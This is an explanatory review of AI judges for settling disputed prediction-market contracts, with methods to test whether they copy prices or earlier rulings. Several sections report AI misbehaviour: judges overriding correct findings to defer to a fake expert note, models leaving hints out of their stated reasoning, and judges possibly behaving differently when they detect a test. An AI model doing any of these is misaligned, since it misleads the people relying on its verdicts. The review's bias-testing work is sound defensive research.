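In Kota's example of shared bias, three models gave plausible arguments for the same wrong verdict. The contract was on whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The models' sources estimated the House version's cuts at about $625 billion and reported that the Senate version would cut over $200 billion more. All three models added these to get roughly $825 billion, which is above the threshold. But they answered No because no source confirmed that a bill had become law, while Kalshi's answer was Yes.

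The models were right that the pages did not prove the bill had passed, but the pages also gave no reason to think it had failed. The correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient, which Kota's prompt did not allow. One could equally call this a retrieval failure, because a single page on the signing would have settled the matter. Kota proposes letting models abstain, which would probably catch many such errors. UMA's bot already has this option, called "Too Early", and its 78% shows the drawback.

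### What a jury should gain, and why it doesn't

The case for panels rests on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result. If each member of a jury is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority is right more often than any one member, and a larger jury does better still. With three judges who are each right 82% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

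0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.551 + 0.363 = 0.914

Independent errors would therefore have given Kota's panel about 91%. The actual majority scored 82.9%, barely more than its best member.

The models tended to fail on the same questions. Kota measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between pairs of models' errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means both models fail on exactly the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with 19% across all questions. If the errors had been independent, all three models would have been wrong on about 7 of the 1,189 questions (0.18³ × 1,189). By his figures, all three were wrong on 114, which is more than half of the panel's errors.

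Shared exposure alone can cause this. Suppose that in 10% of cases every judge reads the same misleading page and gets the answer wrong. In the remaining cases their errors are independent and each judge is right 91% of the time, so a single judge is still right 82% of the time overall.

| Number of judges | Independent errors | A shared page misleads all of them in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
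| 3 | 91% | 88% |
| 5 | 96% | 89% |
| 11 | 99% | 90% |

No jury in the right-hand column can exceed 90%, however large. The errors in this example have a correlation of about 0.51, slightly below the lowest Kota found, so his panel was in an even worse position. His experiment cannot show how much of the correlation came from the pages rather than from similar training, because all three models read the same material. Repeating it with a separate search for each model would help separate the two. Chainlink, whose business is combining independent reports, also doubts that consensus among models can remove biases they share through training.

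### GenLayer's growing juries

GenLayer is a blockchain network whose contracts can use language models and web pages. It relies on juries that grow. The jurors are *validators*, participants' computers that each run an AI model. GenLayer's documents describe the process as follows.

1. The network picks a small group of validators at random, five by default according to GenLayer's *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism*. One of them, the leader, proposes an answer.
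2. The others work on the case independently and submit encrypted votes, which they reveal afterwards. A majority accepts or rejects the answer.
3. Anyone can appeal within a set period by posting a deposit. More validators then join and decide whether to reopen the case. If they do, a new leader produces a new answer, and the enlarged group reviews it.
4. Each further appeal doubles the number of validators until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. The last decision is binding.

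GenLayer cites Condorcet's theorem and describes its validators as independent reasoners. Encrypting the votes protects independence within a round, since validators can't copy votes they can't see, and a mix of models should reduce errors peculiar to one model. But if every validator's search returns the same misleading article, adding validators will not help. In the example above, going from 5 judges to 11 adds half a percentage point.

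Appeals weaken independence further. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, the new validators start by reviewing the existing decision, so they see the earlier verdict before forming their own. The same page says they join the original validators, whereas GenLayer's overview describes the appeal jury as a fresh set. If the original validators vote again, they may simply repeat their earlier votes. GenLayer's documents explain the mechanism but give no accuracy figures, so how well it works on disputed contracts is still unknown.

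### Debate among models

Kota also tested a panel in which each of three models answered alone, read the other two models' reasoning with the names removed, and then answered again. The panel's accuracy was 76.1%, lower than that of any single model. He attributes the drop to his fifth type of failure, *persuasive error propagation*, in which a confident model's wrong answer leads another to change its correct answer.

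His own counts don't support that explanation. After reading one another's reasoning, the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The debating panel lost 81 questions compared with the simple majority vote. Even if every harmful change had lost the panel a question and no helpful change had gained one, the debate would explain only 45 of the 81.

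Most of the drop in accuracy came before the debate began. The OpenAI model ended at 74.4% after a net loss of ten correct answers, so it must have started the debate at about 75%, down from the 82% it scored as a single judge. When all three models agreed from the start, they were right 80% of the time in the debate run and 88% of the time in the run without debate. The two runs used differently worded prompts, which may be the cause. Rerunning the debate with the original prompt would show whether it is.

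This debate therefore changed very little, as expected, since the prompt told the models to change an answer only if they found a specific error. The OpenAI model got worse, with 26 changes for the worse and 16 for the better, while DeepSeek improved, with 3 for the worse and 9 for the better. Other researchers have found larger effects in both directions. Kota cites a study in which debate raised accuracy in arithmetic from about 70% to 95%, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites research in which debate lowered accuracy. There is less reason to expect the better argument to win in a dispute over whether a jacket belongs to a suit than in arithmetic, where anyone can check the steps.

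### Disagreement as a signal for escalation

Panels are more useful for deciding which cases need human review. Kota's three models were right 88% of the time when they agreed without a debate, but when they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. Among unanimous verdicts, accuracy also varied with the models' stated confidence.

| Verdict | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
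| Unanimous, average confidence in the upper half | 563 | 97.9% |
| Unanimous, average confidence in the lower half | 415 | 75.4% |
| Split, either level of confidence | 211 | 57.8% |

Kota suggests settling the first group automatically and escalating the rest to people. Automatic settlement would cover 47% of the questions with 97.87% accuracy. An exchange with 10,000 similar contracts would resolve about 4,700 automatically, about 100 of them wrongly, and send about 5,300 to staff. That is a real improvement over letting the panel resolve every contract, which would produce about 1,700 errors. But 100 errors is still a lot of wrong payments, and Kota's questions were not selected for being disputed.

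He also chose the confidence threshold of 0.91 using the same questions on which he measured the result, so accuracy on new questions could be lower. A proper test would fix the threshold first and then apply it to later contracts.

The rule is also least reliable when the models have had the most exposure to the dispute. If all three models read a page that reports the official resolution, they will agree with high confidence. Some of Kota's 563 questions may have been easy for that reason. In a live dispute, a false report or an old ruling could also convince all three, and the rule would then automatically settle a case that a person should review. A split vote is a good reason to escalate, but unanimous verdicts also need spot checks.

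### Questions without a market

The cleanest evidence on whether models can resolve questions at all comes from forecasting research. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. The questions were new and nobody had bet on them, so there was no public dispute or official ruling for the judges to find.

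Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered each question. If they disagreed, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also answered. Each agent was prompted to read the criteria very literally, write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question, and list its searches and the weakest points of its reasoning.

An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four errors. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. The expert worked from the evidence, so this figure measures accuracy rather than agreement with an official ruling, and it is more informative than a higher score against UMA's votes would be. But the questions were unusually clear, because the researchers started with 14,073 and kept only those that other AI agents rated as unambiguous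 and certain to be resolvable.

In two of the four errors, the system failed to annul a question that had no valid answer. The expert thought that three of the 100 questions should be annulled, and the system annulled one of them. The Gemini agents would not have annulled any question in the full set. All five annulments came from Opus, which saw only the 131 questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed. Failing to annul is a worrying tendency in a judge of disputes, because sometimes a contract cannot be resolved as written.

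The agents also had trouble showing that something had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents found no news of it and got the answer wrong, because the evidence was in a database they had not searched. A lack of news coverage is good evidence that a major event did not happen, but very weak evidence that an obscure entry was not added to a government list.

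Two of the three Gemini agents in Bosse and colleagues' study had the same prompt, and they disagreed with each other on 70 questions. Each disagreed with the third, which had a different prompt, on about 100. This is a small clue that varying the prompt can make a panel somewhat more diverse even within one model, although all three agents still made some of the same mistakes.

### Newer models

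Developers have released stronger models since these studies, so the scores probably understate what a current model could do on the same contracts. The studies contain hints of this. On the 259 disputed markets, the three best models were newer than GPT-4o and beat it by about ten percentage points. On a question about federal road safety grants, Opus 4.5 could find archived copies of a government page from the right period, while Gemini 3 Pro relied on a "last updated" date on the current page.

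Better models should make fewer mistakes with dates, long documents and databases, but they may not do better when the criteria are vague or every source repeats the same error. Higher agreement rates on old disputes won't settle this, because the models may have already seen those disputes. Kalshi's Harrison, which compares its answer with those of two employees on live contracts, could provide better evidence, but The Paypers' account includes no accuracy figure. The most useful number would be how often Harrison disagreed with both employees and turned out to be right.

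## How to detect that a verdict came from the dispute

An exchange can better tell whether an AI judge worked out its answers or picked them up from the dispute if it changes one thing the judge sees, runs the judge again and compares the verdicts. The judge's agreement rate can't show this.

### Start with a plain repeat

Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some verdicts will change even if the exchange has no effect. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran a small forecasting model twice on the same questions, and 12% of its forecasts crossed the 50% line by chance. A test has to find more changes than this background rate would produce. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* therefore measures the *excess*, which is the share of verdicts that change when researchers add a cue minus the share that change on a plain repeat.

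Both runs also need the same evidence. A live search can return new pages an hour later, so the exchange should save the pages from the first search and give them to the judge in every run. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for forecasting. It replays settled Polymarket contracts against a frozen copy of public Reddit posts, and the model can read only posts from before a chosen date.

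### Hiding or altering the price

In a price test, the exchange changes the price in the packet but keeps the model, prompt, rules and evidence the same. If more verdicts change than when the exchange reruns the original packet, the price is affecting the verdicts. This directly tests Gensyn's condition for a neutral judge, because only the market state changes.

The exchange can hide the price from the judge or show a false one. Hiding it reveals what the judge would decide without it, but also shortens the prompt, which could affect the answer. Showing 10% in one run and 90% in the other keeps the prompt the same length, and the wide gap makes a small effect easier to detect. With either method, the exchange has to remove or replace every copy of the price. If a saved article still quotes odds of 8% when the price shown elsewhere is 90%, the two numbers conflict and the judge may discount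 both.

The only way to tell whether a judge copied the market price or agreed with it independently is to alter the price it sees and check whether its verdict changes. Checking whether verdicts track prices, as the forecasts in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* did, isn't enough, because a good judge and a good market will often agree when they have the same evidence. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may copy human forecasts in its context, and offers as reassurance that its system correlated less with the market than a conventional statistical model did, but that comparison can't separate copying from independent agreement either. *Profit Mirage* (2025) applies the idea of altering inputs to AI trading agents, changing past prices and news to detect whether the agents rely on leaked information.

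Even an irrelevant number can shift a model's answer towards it. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found this effect in most of the models it tested, including strong reasoning models, though more advanced models were less affected.

### A price test on 200 disputes

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the method. An exchange has its judge rule twice on each of 200 past disputes, once with Yes at 10% and once with Yes at 90%.

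| | Rules Yes at 90% | Rules No at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Rules Yes at 10% | 63 | 5 |
| Rules No at 10% | 21 | 111 |

The judge gives the same verdict at prices of 10% and 90% in 174 disputes. In 21 it follows the price, ruling No at 10% and Yes at 90%. In the remaining 5 it does the opposite.

McNemar's test, a paired test, compares each dispute with itself, so it doesn't matter that some disputes are harder than others. The test ignores the 174 unchanged verdicts because they give no information about direction. If the price had no effect, each of the 26 changes would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 21 to 5 would then occur about once in 400 tries, so chance is a poor explanation.

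The price also raises the number of Yes verdicts from 68 to 84 out of 200, an increase of 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 13). A sample of 200 disputes is therefore enough to detect the influence of the price but not to measure it precisely.

Three things could mislead the exchange:

- The price might push some verdicts towards it and others away, so that the two directions cancel. The exchange should therefore also compare the total number of changes with a plain repeat. If a repeat changed 10 verdicts, the excess here would be 16 out of 200, again 8%.
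- Several contracts may concern the same event. Their verdicts will tend to change together, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.
- A judge that remembers the official rulings from training may stick to them at any price. The test would then understate how much the price would affect it in a live dispute, so it is better to use disputes from after the training cutoff.

Cost is not a major obstacle. Kota puts the cost of UMA's bot at about half a cent per resolution. At that rate, the exchange could run all 200 disputes three times at each price for $6, although a judge that does long research would cost more.

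### How many changed verdicts are too many?

There is no accepted limit on bias for a judge whose verdicts determine payouts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* calls a judge biased only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its excess is above 5 in 100, and describes this margin as a judgement call. The invented judge above would not count as biased under this rule, but it would with 800 disputes and the same proportions, because its interval would then run from about 5.6 to 10.4 in 100.

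A margin of 5 in 100 may be reasonable for comparing chatbots, but it is too generous for disputed markets. Wen and colleagues counted 558 disputed Polymarket events, which had about $972 million in total trading. An 8% effect would mean about 45 of those rulings could depend on whether traders had put Yes at 10% or 90%.

The average also understates the danger, because traders can choose which contracts to manipulate. Suppose a trader's Yes shares will pay $1 million if the verdict is Yes. If pushing the price from 10% to 90% raises the chance of that verdict by 8 percentage points, the push is worth $80,000 to her. Even a 1-point increase is worth $10,000, and a brief push on a thinly traded contract might cost less than that.

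The tolerable effect is therefore close to zero, and a test of 200 disputes can't show that the actual effect is that small. Even if no verdict changed in the test, the true rate of changed verdicts could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. An exchange that finds any clear effect should hide the price from the judge instead of arguing about whether the effect is small enough.

### Inserting a false ruling

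An exchange can test whether a judge defers to earlier verdicts by adding a false ruling to the packet and changing nothing else. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published version of this test. Its judges assessed the work of AI agents and could check it with tools such as web search or database access.

The researchers ran each judge three times and took the majority verdict. They then ran the judge three more times with an added note that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The note contained no evidence. The table shows the results for checking claims on the open web, the task most like resolving a contract.

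| Judge | Correct verdicts that the note made wrong |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 of 113 (36%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 of 110 (27%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 of 107 (14%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7 of 109 (6%) |

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Across all five sets of tasks, Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note, at 76.3%, but it would be the least accurate, at 47.0%, if the note always contradicted the right answer.

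More research by the judge doesn't necessarily help. In at least two thirds of the harmful changes that the two Claude judges made, the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it to agree with the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had correctly copied all 200 customer records into a database, and then wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

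Other changes were subtler and closer to a dispute over what counts as a suit. An agent had to identify musical instruments in a museum's collection and called one a huqin, while the museum called it an erhu, which is a type of huqin. Without the note, the judge accepted the answer as close enough in two of three runs. With the note, it found the same fact but ruled the answer incorrect. The example is only suggestive, since the judge also failed the answer once without the note. But it shows how an earlier ruling could change a judge's reading of a word without changing any fact.

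The details of the experiment matter for anyone who wants to repeat it on contracts:

- A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as an irrelevant sentence of equal length. A test should include such a sentence as a control.
- The effect roughly halved when the note appeared in the middle of the agent's record instead of in the instructions. A market judge would usually meet a ruling on a web page, so that is where the false one belongs.
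- On web claims, notes that the work had failed overturned 53% of correct verdicts, and notes that it had succeeded overturned 14%. An exchange should therefore test false Yes and false No rulings separately.
- Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work changed 11% of correct verdicts on average, though some of those changes may have been ordinary variation between runs.

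Following an earlier verdict can sometimes help. Sonnet 4.6 also corrected 30% of its wrong verdicts after seeing the expert's note, and across the four judges about a third of such corrections came from better investigation. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews cut Sonnet's harmful changes from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the helpful ones from 30% to 12%. The warning is probably still worth using for disputed contracts, because a judge that follows earlier rulings gives no independent check on them.

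False evidence can have an even larger effect than a false verdict. In Zhang and Stadie (2026), *One Fabrication Is Enough*, a simple forecasting system reversed 74% to 82% of its opposing forecasts after reading one fake news article.

### Majorities, experts and citations

Researchers have also tested weaker cues, mostly on judges that choose the better of two texts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that a claim that most people preferred the worse answer biased none of the five 2026 LLM judges it tested, but an invented citation on the better answer changed their verdicts.

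The paper also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Adding an invented citation to the better answer cut the typical model's accuracy from 66% to 41%, because the models became less likely to choose that answer. If market judges react the same way, a dead link could count against a true claim.

These results don't transfer reliably even between closely related models. A stated majority changed 6 in 100 of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts beyond chance, but 26 in 100 for a decision model that Perplexity built from it. An exchange should therefore repeat its tests whenever the judge's model changes.

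Labels saying who wrote a text can also affect a verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) found in *The Judge Who Never Admits* that six older models tended to favour answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's, and both over those labelled as an AI's. A judge could similarly give more weight to a comment from a trader who claims to be a lawyer.

### Removing the market's pages

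Another test is to delete the contract's page, and every page that quotes it, from the packet. If the verdict changes, the judge may have relied on the dispute, but it may also have lost real evidence, such as the regulatory filing reported in coverage of the Strategy dispute. The exchange should add any such document to the packet before removing the article that reported it.

Changing the number of pages can also affect the answer. When Lu and Zhang added five balanced articles to the evidence, their small model switched 30% of its No forecasts to Yes and 17% of its Yes forecasts to No, compared with 12% when they simply repeated the run. The verdict from a packet without the dispute pages should therefore be compared with the verdict from a packet that has lost the same number of unrelated pages.

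Finding every page that quotes the market is hard. A program can search for the exchange's name and the contract's title, but it may miss a reporter's remark that "bettors" expect a certain outcome. A new search limited by date doesn't solve this, because Paleka and colleagues showed that such searches can still return material shaped by later events. If the verdict stays the same after all these pages are removed, they weren't necessary for it, but the judge could still be repeating a ruling from its training data.

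### Tracing each claim to its first source

An exchange can also check the sources behind a verdict without rerunning the judge:

1. List each factual claim in the judge's explanation.
2. Open the page it cites and check that the page supports the claim.
3. Follow that page's own sources back to the earliest one, such as a photograph, a transcript or an official filing.
4. Mark any claim that ends at the market's price, a trader's comment or an earlier ruling.
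5. Count the separate starting points that remain.

Suppose a judge cites four pages for ruling that Zelenskyy did not wear a suit. Two are news stories about UMA's vote, one is the record of that vote, and one is a photograph from The Hague. The first three all trace back to the vote, so only the photograph is evidence of what he wore.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) automates a similar process for forecasts. It splits a model's reasoning into individual claims and dates the information behind each, to find claims that depend on later events. A version for prediction markets would also trace each claim to its source.

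The exchange shouldn't leave this work to the judge. Lu and Zhang labelled the same fabricated articles as coming from major news agencies, from obscure sites or from the outlets most common in their archive. The labels barely changed how far the articles moved the forecasts. The models tested were small, and larger ones may be more careful.

A more basic limit of tracing is that a citation shows where a claim came from but not whether it decided the verdict. A judge could cite the photograph but base its verdict on the vote.

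### Testing for memory

The usual test for memorized answers compares a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, which researchers usually take as a sign of leakage.

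Zhang and Stadie attribute the pattern to recency. A model legitimately knows more about the world just before its cutoff than about the world a year later. They prove that researchers can't separate this knowledge from memorized answers using only forecasts and outcomes, however many questions they use. Recency may therefore explain part of the gap that Li, Wang and colleagues found between older and newer Metaculus questions. A judge with a full packet of evidence should depend less on background knowledge than a forecaster does, but nobody seems to have measured how much less.

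Zhang and Stadie propose two better designs. One looks for a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff, since background knowledge should fade gradually while memorized answers should stop there. The other compares the model with a control whose training data can't include the answers. For example, suppose a judge agrees with 92% of rulings from before its cutoff and 80% of later ones, while a control trained before any of the disputes agrees with 87% and 78%. The judge's agreement falls by 12 points and the control's by 9, so the estimated leakage is 3 points. This estimate requires a control that loses accuracy over time at the same rate as the judge would without leakage. Zhang and Stadie deliberately tested an unsuitable control, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it made leakage appear larger.

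They checked both methods by planting leaks. They trained two copies of a model on the same documents, except that one copy's documents also stated how the questions had turned out. The methods detected the leak in that copy. On real models, they found one clear sign of leakage, in GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. The other results were consistent with no leakage, but the tests could have missed small effects.

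Renaming people and shifting dates also makes recall harder, but a president in military-style clothes at a wartime summit is easy to recognise under any name. Zhang and Stadie review research showing that membership inference, the use of statistical tests to tell whether a text was in the training data, does little better than chance on large models.

The simplest test is to ask the judge for the outcome without giving it evidence or a search tool. A judge that names the correct ruling, with details it could not have guessed, has probably seen it. A correct Yes or No alone is weak evidence, because most contracts resolve to No. In their study of fake news, Zhang and Stadie asked five models about roughly 20 dated events from 2026, and every model answered "unknown" each time. This is only limited reassurance, because a model that recalled 14% of such events would still have about a one-in-twenty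 chance of recalling none out of 20. A model that fails to state a ruling may also still lean towards it when it reads the case.

### Why the judge's reasons are weak evidence

Checking the judge's explanation for mentions of the price or an earlier ruling is easier but unreliable, because models often leave out what influenced them. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether reasoning models mention the hints they use to reach an answer. According to the summary in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 frequently failed to do so, mentioning some kinds of hints as little as 25% of the time.

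Newer work separates the working notes a model writes before answering from the answer itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its notes but in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. These figures are rough because they come from keyword counts, but the gap is too large to be a counting error. An exchange that can see the working notes should keep them, because the published explanation may omit the model's acknowledgment of the dispute.

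*The Silent Judge* found the same gap in judges' reasons. Later results suggest that admitting an influence doesn't remove it. Marioriyad and colleagues labelled one of two texts as new and the other as old, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, though its reasons never mentioned the texts' ages. Qwen3-235B mentioned them 57% of the time, but the swap still moved its choices by 32 points.

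*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. The objection is fair, since a hint might prompt a model to find a sound argument, which it then reports accurately. The paper's experiments used small models, but the argument doesn't depend on their size. It still does little to help an exchange, because an accurate account of the model's argument would not reveal that an earlier ruling had prompted it.

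If a judge writes that it defers to UMA's vote, the exchange has good evidence that the verdict depends on the vote, but the exchange learns very little when a judge never mentions it.

### What researchers have tried on real contracts

Almost all of these tests come from other uses of AI.

| Test | Closest published use |
|---|---|
| Plain repeat | Rulings on disputed Polymarket contracts |
| Altered price | AI trading agents |
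| False earlier ruling | Judges of AI agents' work |
| Removing pages | Forecasts with and without pages that leak the answer |
| Tracing claims | Dating the claims in forecasts |
| Before and after the cutoff | Forecasts, including on market questions |
| Renaming | Financial backtests |
| No evidence | Preliminary checks in forecasting studies |

Wen and colleagues ran each model three times, and these runs are the plain repeats. Gensyn recommends auditing a judge's errors on past contracts but reports no audit. No published study seems to have altered the price or inserted a false ruling while an AI judge resolved a real contract, though exchanges may have done so privately.

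A judge that detects a test might also be less influenced by the price than it would be in normal use. A price of 10% on an event that every newspaper has confirmed could reveal the test, as could a request to settle a contract from last year. An exchange can reduce this risk by testing during live disputes. It can give a second copy of the judge the same packet with a moderately different price, and count only the first copy's verdict. Neither packet would look much like a test, and neither copy could recall the official ruling because it wouldn't exist yet.

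## Fixing the model, the prompt and the evidence before trading

Tests can reveal that an AI judge follows the price or an earlier ruling. An exchange can also try to keep the judge from seeing either one by deciding how the judge will work before anyone bets. A *pinned model* is an exact model version and prompt that the exchange fixes before trading starts and uses unchanged at resolution.

### From publication to verdict

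Hall proposes fixing the model, the prompt and the sources. A fuller version would also fix the date range for searches and a rule for deciding the outcome when runs disagree.

1. Before trading, the exchange publishes the model version and its settings, the full prompt, the permitted sources, the search dates and the tie rule.
2. It computes a *hash* of these documents, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and records the code on a blockchain.
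3. Traders read the documents and decide whether to bet.
4. After the deadline, the exchange gathers evidence from the permitted sources and runs the model as often as the tie rule requires.
5. It pays out on the result and publishes the evidence and the model's answers.

| What the exchange fixes | What this prevents | What can still reach the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Learning about the later dispute in training | Anything it reads; rulings from before its training cutoff |
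| Prompt | Adding a price or a hint during the dispute | A price that the original prompt asks for |
| Permitted sources | Reading the contract's page or traders' forums | Odds and rulings quoted by permitted outlets |
| Search dates | Reading most of what people wrote later | Disputes inside the period, and pages that editors have updated |
| Tie rule | Picking the most convenient run | Mistakes that every run shares |

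If an exchange had pinned a model when the suit contract opened, the model's training data could not have covered Zelenskyy's appearance in The Hague or the earlier ruling on his Berlin outfit. But the model could still have found reports of both through an open web search.

Gensyn runs an exchange along these lines called Delphi, which opened in April 2026 according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). One of Gensyn's investors is a16z crypto, which published Hall's proposal. Whoever creates a Delphi market chooses the judge, the sources and the prompt, and traders can see all three before betting. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* reports that the company can't rewrite a market after launch, and that testing showed a vague prompt is the easiest way to get a wrong settlement.

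Delphi offers two kinds of judge. A cloud model, such as GPT-5.3, searches the web. A local model, such as Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, has no internet access, so the market's creator looks up the data and adds it to the end of the prompt. Gensyn's *Create a Market* gives the example of a market on rain in Los Angeles, where the creator would copy the day's rainfall from Weather Underground. With either kind of judge, according to Gensyn's *Settling a Market*, the creator pastes the model's answer into Delphi and selects the matching outcome by hand. If she doesn't do this within 24 hours, the traders get refunds and she loses the money she put in to start the market.

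The local judge can't find the dispute on its own, but its ruling depends on what the creator gives it. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* acknowledges this with the example of a contract on whether oil will pass $120. If the creator enters the true price of $107, the model answers No. If she enters another number, the model rules on that number, and a check of the computation finds nothing wrong. The creator also keeps a position in her own market, so she may have a reason to enter a false number. She would have little chance of getting away with this in a market on rainfall, because anyone can look up the figure. She would have far more room to influence the ruling in a market on a politician's clothes, where she chooses which articles describe them.

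### The blind file

It is better to have someone with no money on the contract select the evidence. This clerk, who may be a person or a program, puts the rules and the evidence in a *blind file* and removes prices, positions and earlier rulings. The judge sees only this file. For the suit contract, the clerk might sort the material as follows.

| Material | In the file? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria, with any official clarification | Yes | The judge has to apply them |
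| Dated photographs and video from Berlin and The Hague | Yes | Both appearances fell within the contract's dates |
| News reports describing the clothes | Yes, without any odds | The criteria named credible reporting as the source |
| Price, volume and traders' holdings | No | They reflect the expected ruling |
| Proposed answers and UMA's votes | No | They are verdicts, not evidence |
| Arguments about what counts as a suit | Yes, without names or positions | The criteria did not define the word |

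The parties' arguments are the hardest part of the file to handle. Without them, the judge might overlook the Yes side's point that the criteria depended on what the press called the outfit, or the No side's point about the missing tie. But including them also exposes the judge to the dispute. The clerk can limit the harm by giving each side the same number of words and deleting any claim about who is winning.

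One of the No side's arguments was an earlier ruling on the Berlin outfit. If the contract says that precedents count, the clerk has to keep the ruling. If the contract doesn't mention them, the clerk should remove it, because it adds only someone else's conclusion to the photographs. An exchange should decide whether precedents count before trading starts, when nobody knows which side the decision will help.

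The clerk can also unintentionally decide the case by choosing which articles to include. Published counts disagreed on whether most outlets had called the outfit a suit, so two honest clerks could assemble files that support different verdicts. The exchange could avoid this by naming, say, twenty outlets in advance and taking the first article from each that describes the clothes. That rule would also exclude most coverage of the dispute, because the dispute began a day later.

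An exchange needs both a blind file and a pinned model, because information about the rulings or votes in a dispute can reach the model through either the file or its training data.

The exchange also needs to stop the clerk from trying several files and submitting the one that gives the result they like best. It can do this by recording a hash of the file before the judge runs.

### Why the same judge can give different answers

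Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects to Hall's plan because a losing trader could run the same model with the same prompt and get the opposite answer, and nobody could tell which run was the real one.

Some of this variation is deliberate, because models normally choose each next word partly at random. Setting the *temperature* to zero makes the model always choose the most likely word, but the answers still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the remaining variation mainly to how busy the server is.

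Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of this batch affects how the chip divides up long sums. One user's result can change slightly depending on how many other people are using the service. When two possible next words are almost tied, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice.

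The lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

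Engineers have since reduced that overhead. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, cut it to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that produces text the fast way, checks it, and redoes only the parts where the check finds a mismatch.

Running a model on different hardware can also change its output. *EigenAI* (Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,000 matching runs on one type of Nvidia chip, but no matches between that type and an older one. In the system it describes, the operator who runs the model publishes a signed receipt with hashes of the request and the answer. Anyone can challenge the answer within a set period, and a committee then repeats the run on the same type of chip. If fewer than two thirds of its members get an identical result, the operator loses a deposit. The request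 can also include a hash of outside documents, which would tie a verdict to a particular blind file.

Gensyn's software for local judges is designed to produce identical results on different hardware, and Gensyn lists support for models of up to 72 billion parameters. Gensyn also warns that the current version may not reproduce some receipts from an older one, so an exchange should keep a copy of the software as well as the model.

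Reproducibility settles which answer is official, but it doesn't make that answer more likely to be right. As Gensyn's *Introducing REE* says, "A receipt is not a lie detector." Suppose a judge would rule Yes in 60% of runs on a close case. Fixing the random choices in advance produces the same ruling every time, but which ruling it produces is still largely luck. Even with 11 independent runs, the majority would be No about a quarter of the time. A good tie rule would send such cases to people, as Kota suggests for split panels.

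### Proving which model ran

Publishing a model's name does not guarantee that the named model gives the verdict. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that a customer requests a model by name and receives text, but nothing in the exchange shows which model produced it. A provider can save money by substituting a smaller or compressed model. The paper cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that did not fit the original model.

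If a model's developers publish its weights (the numbers that training produces), an exchange can repeat some of the work on a copy it trusts. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that detects a heavily compressed model almost perfectly from about 300 tokens of output, even when runs are not exactly reproducible.

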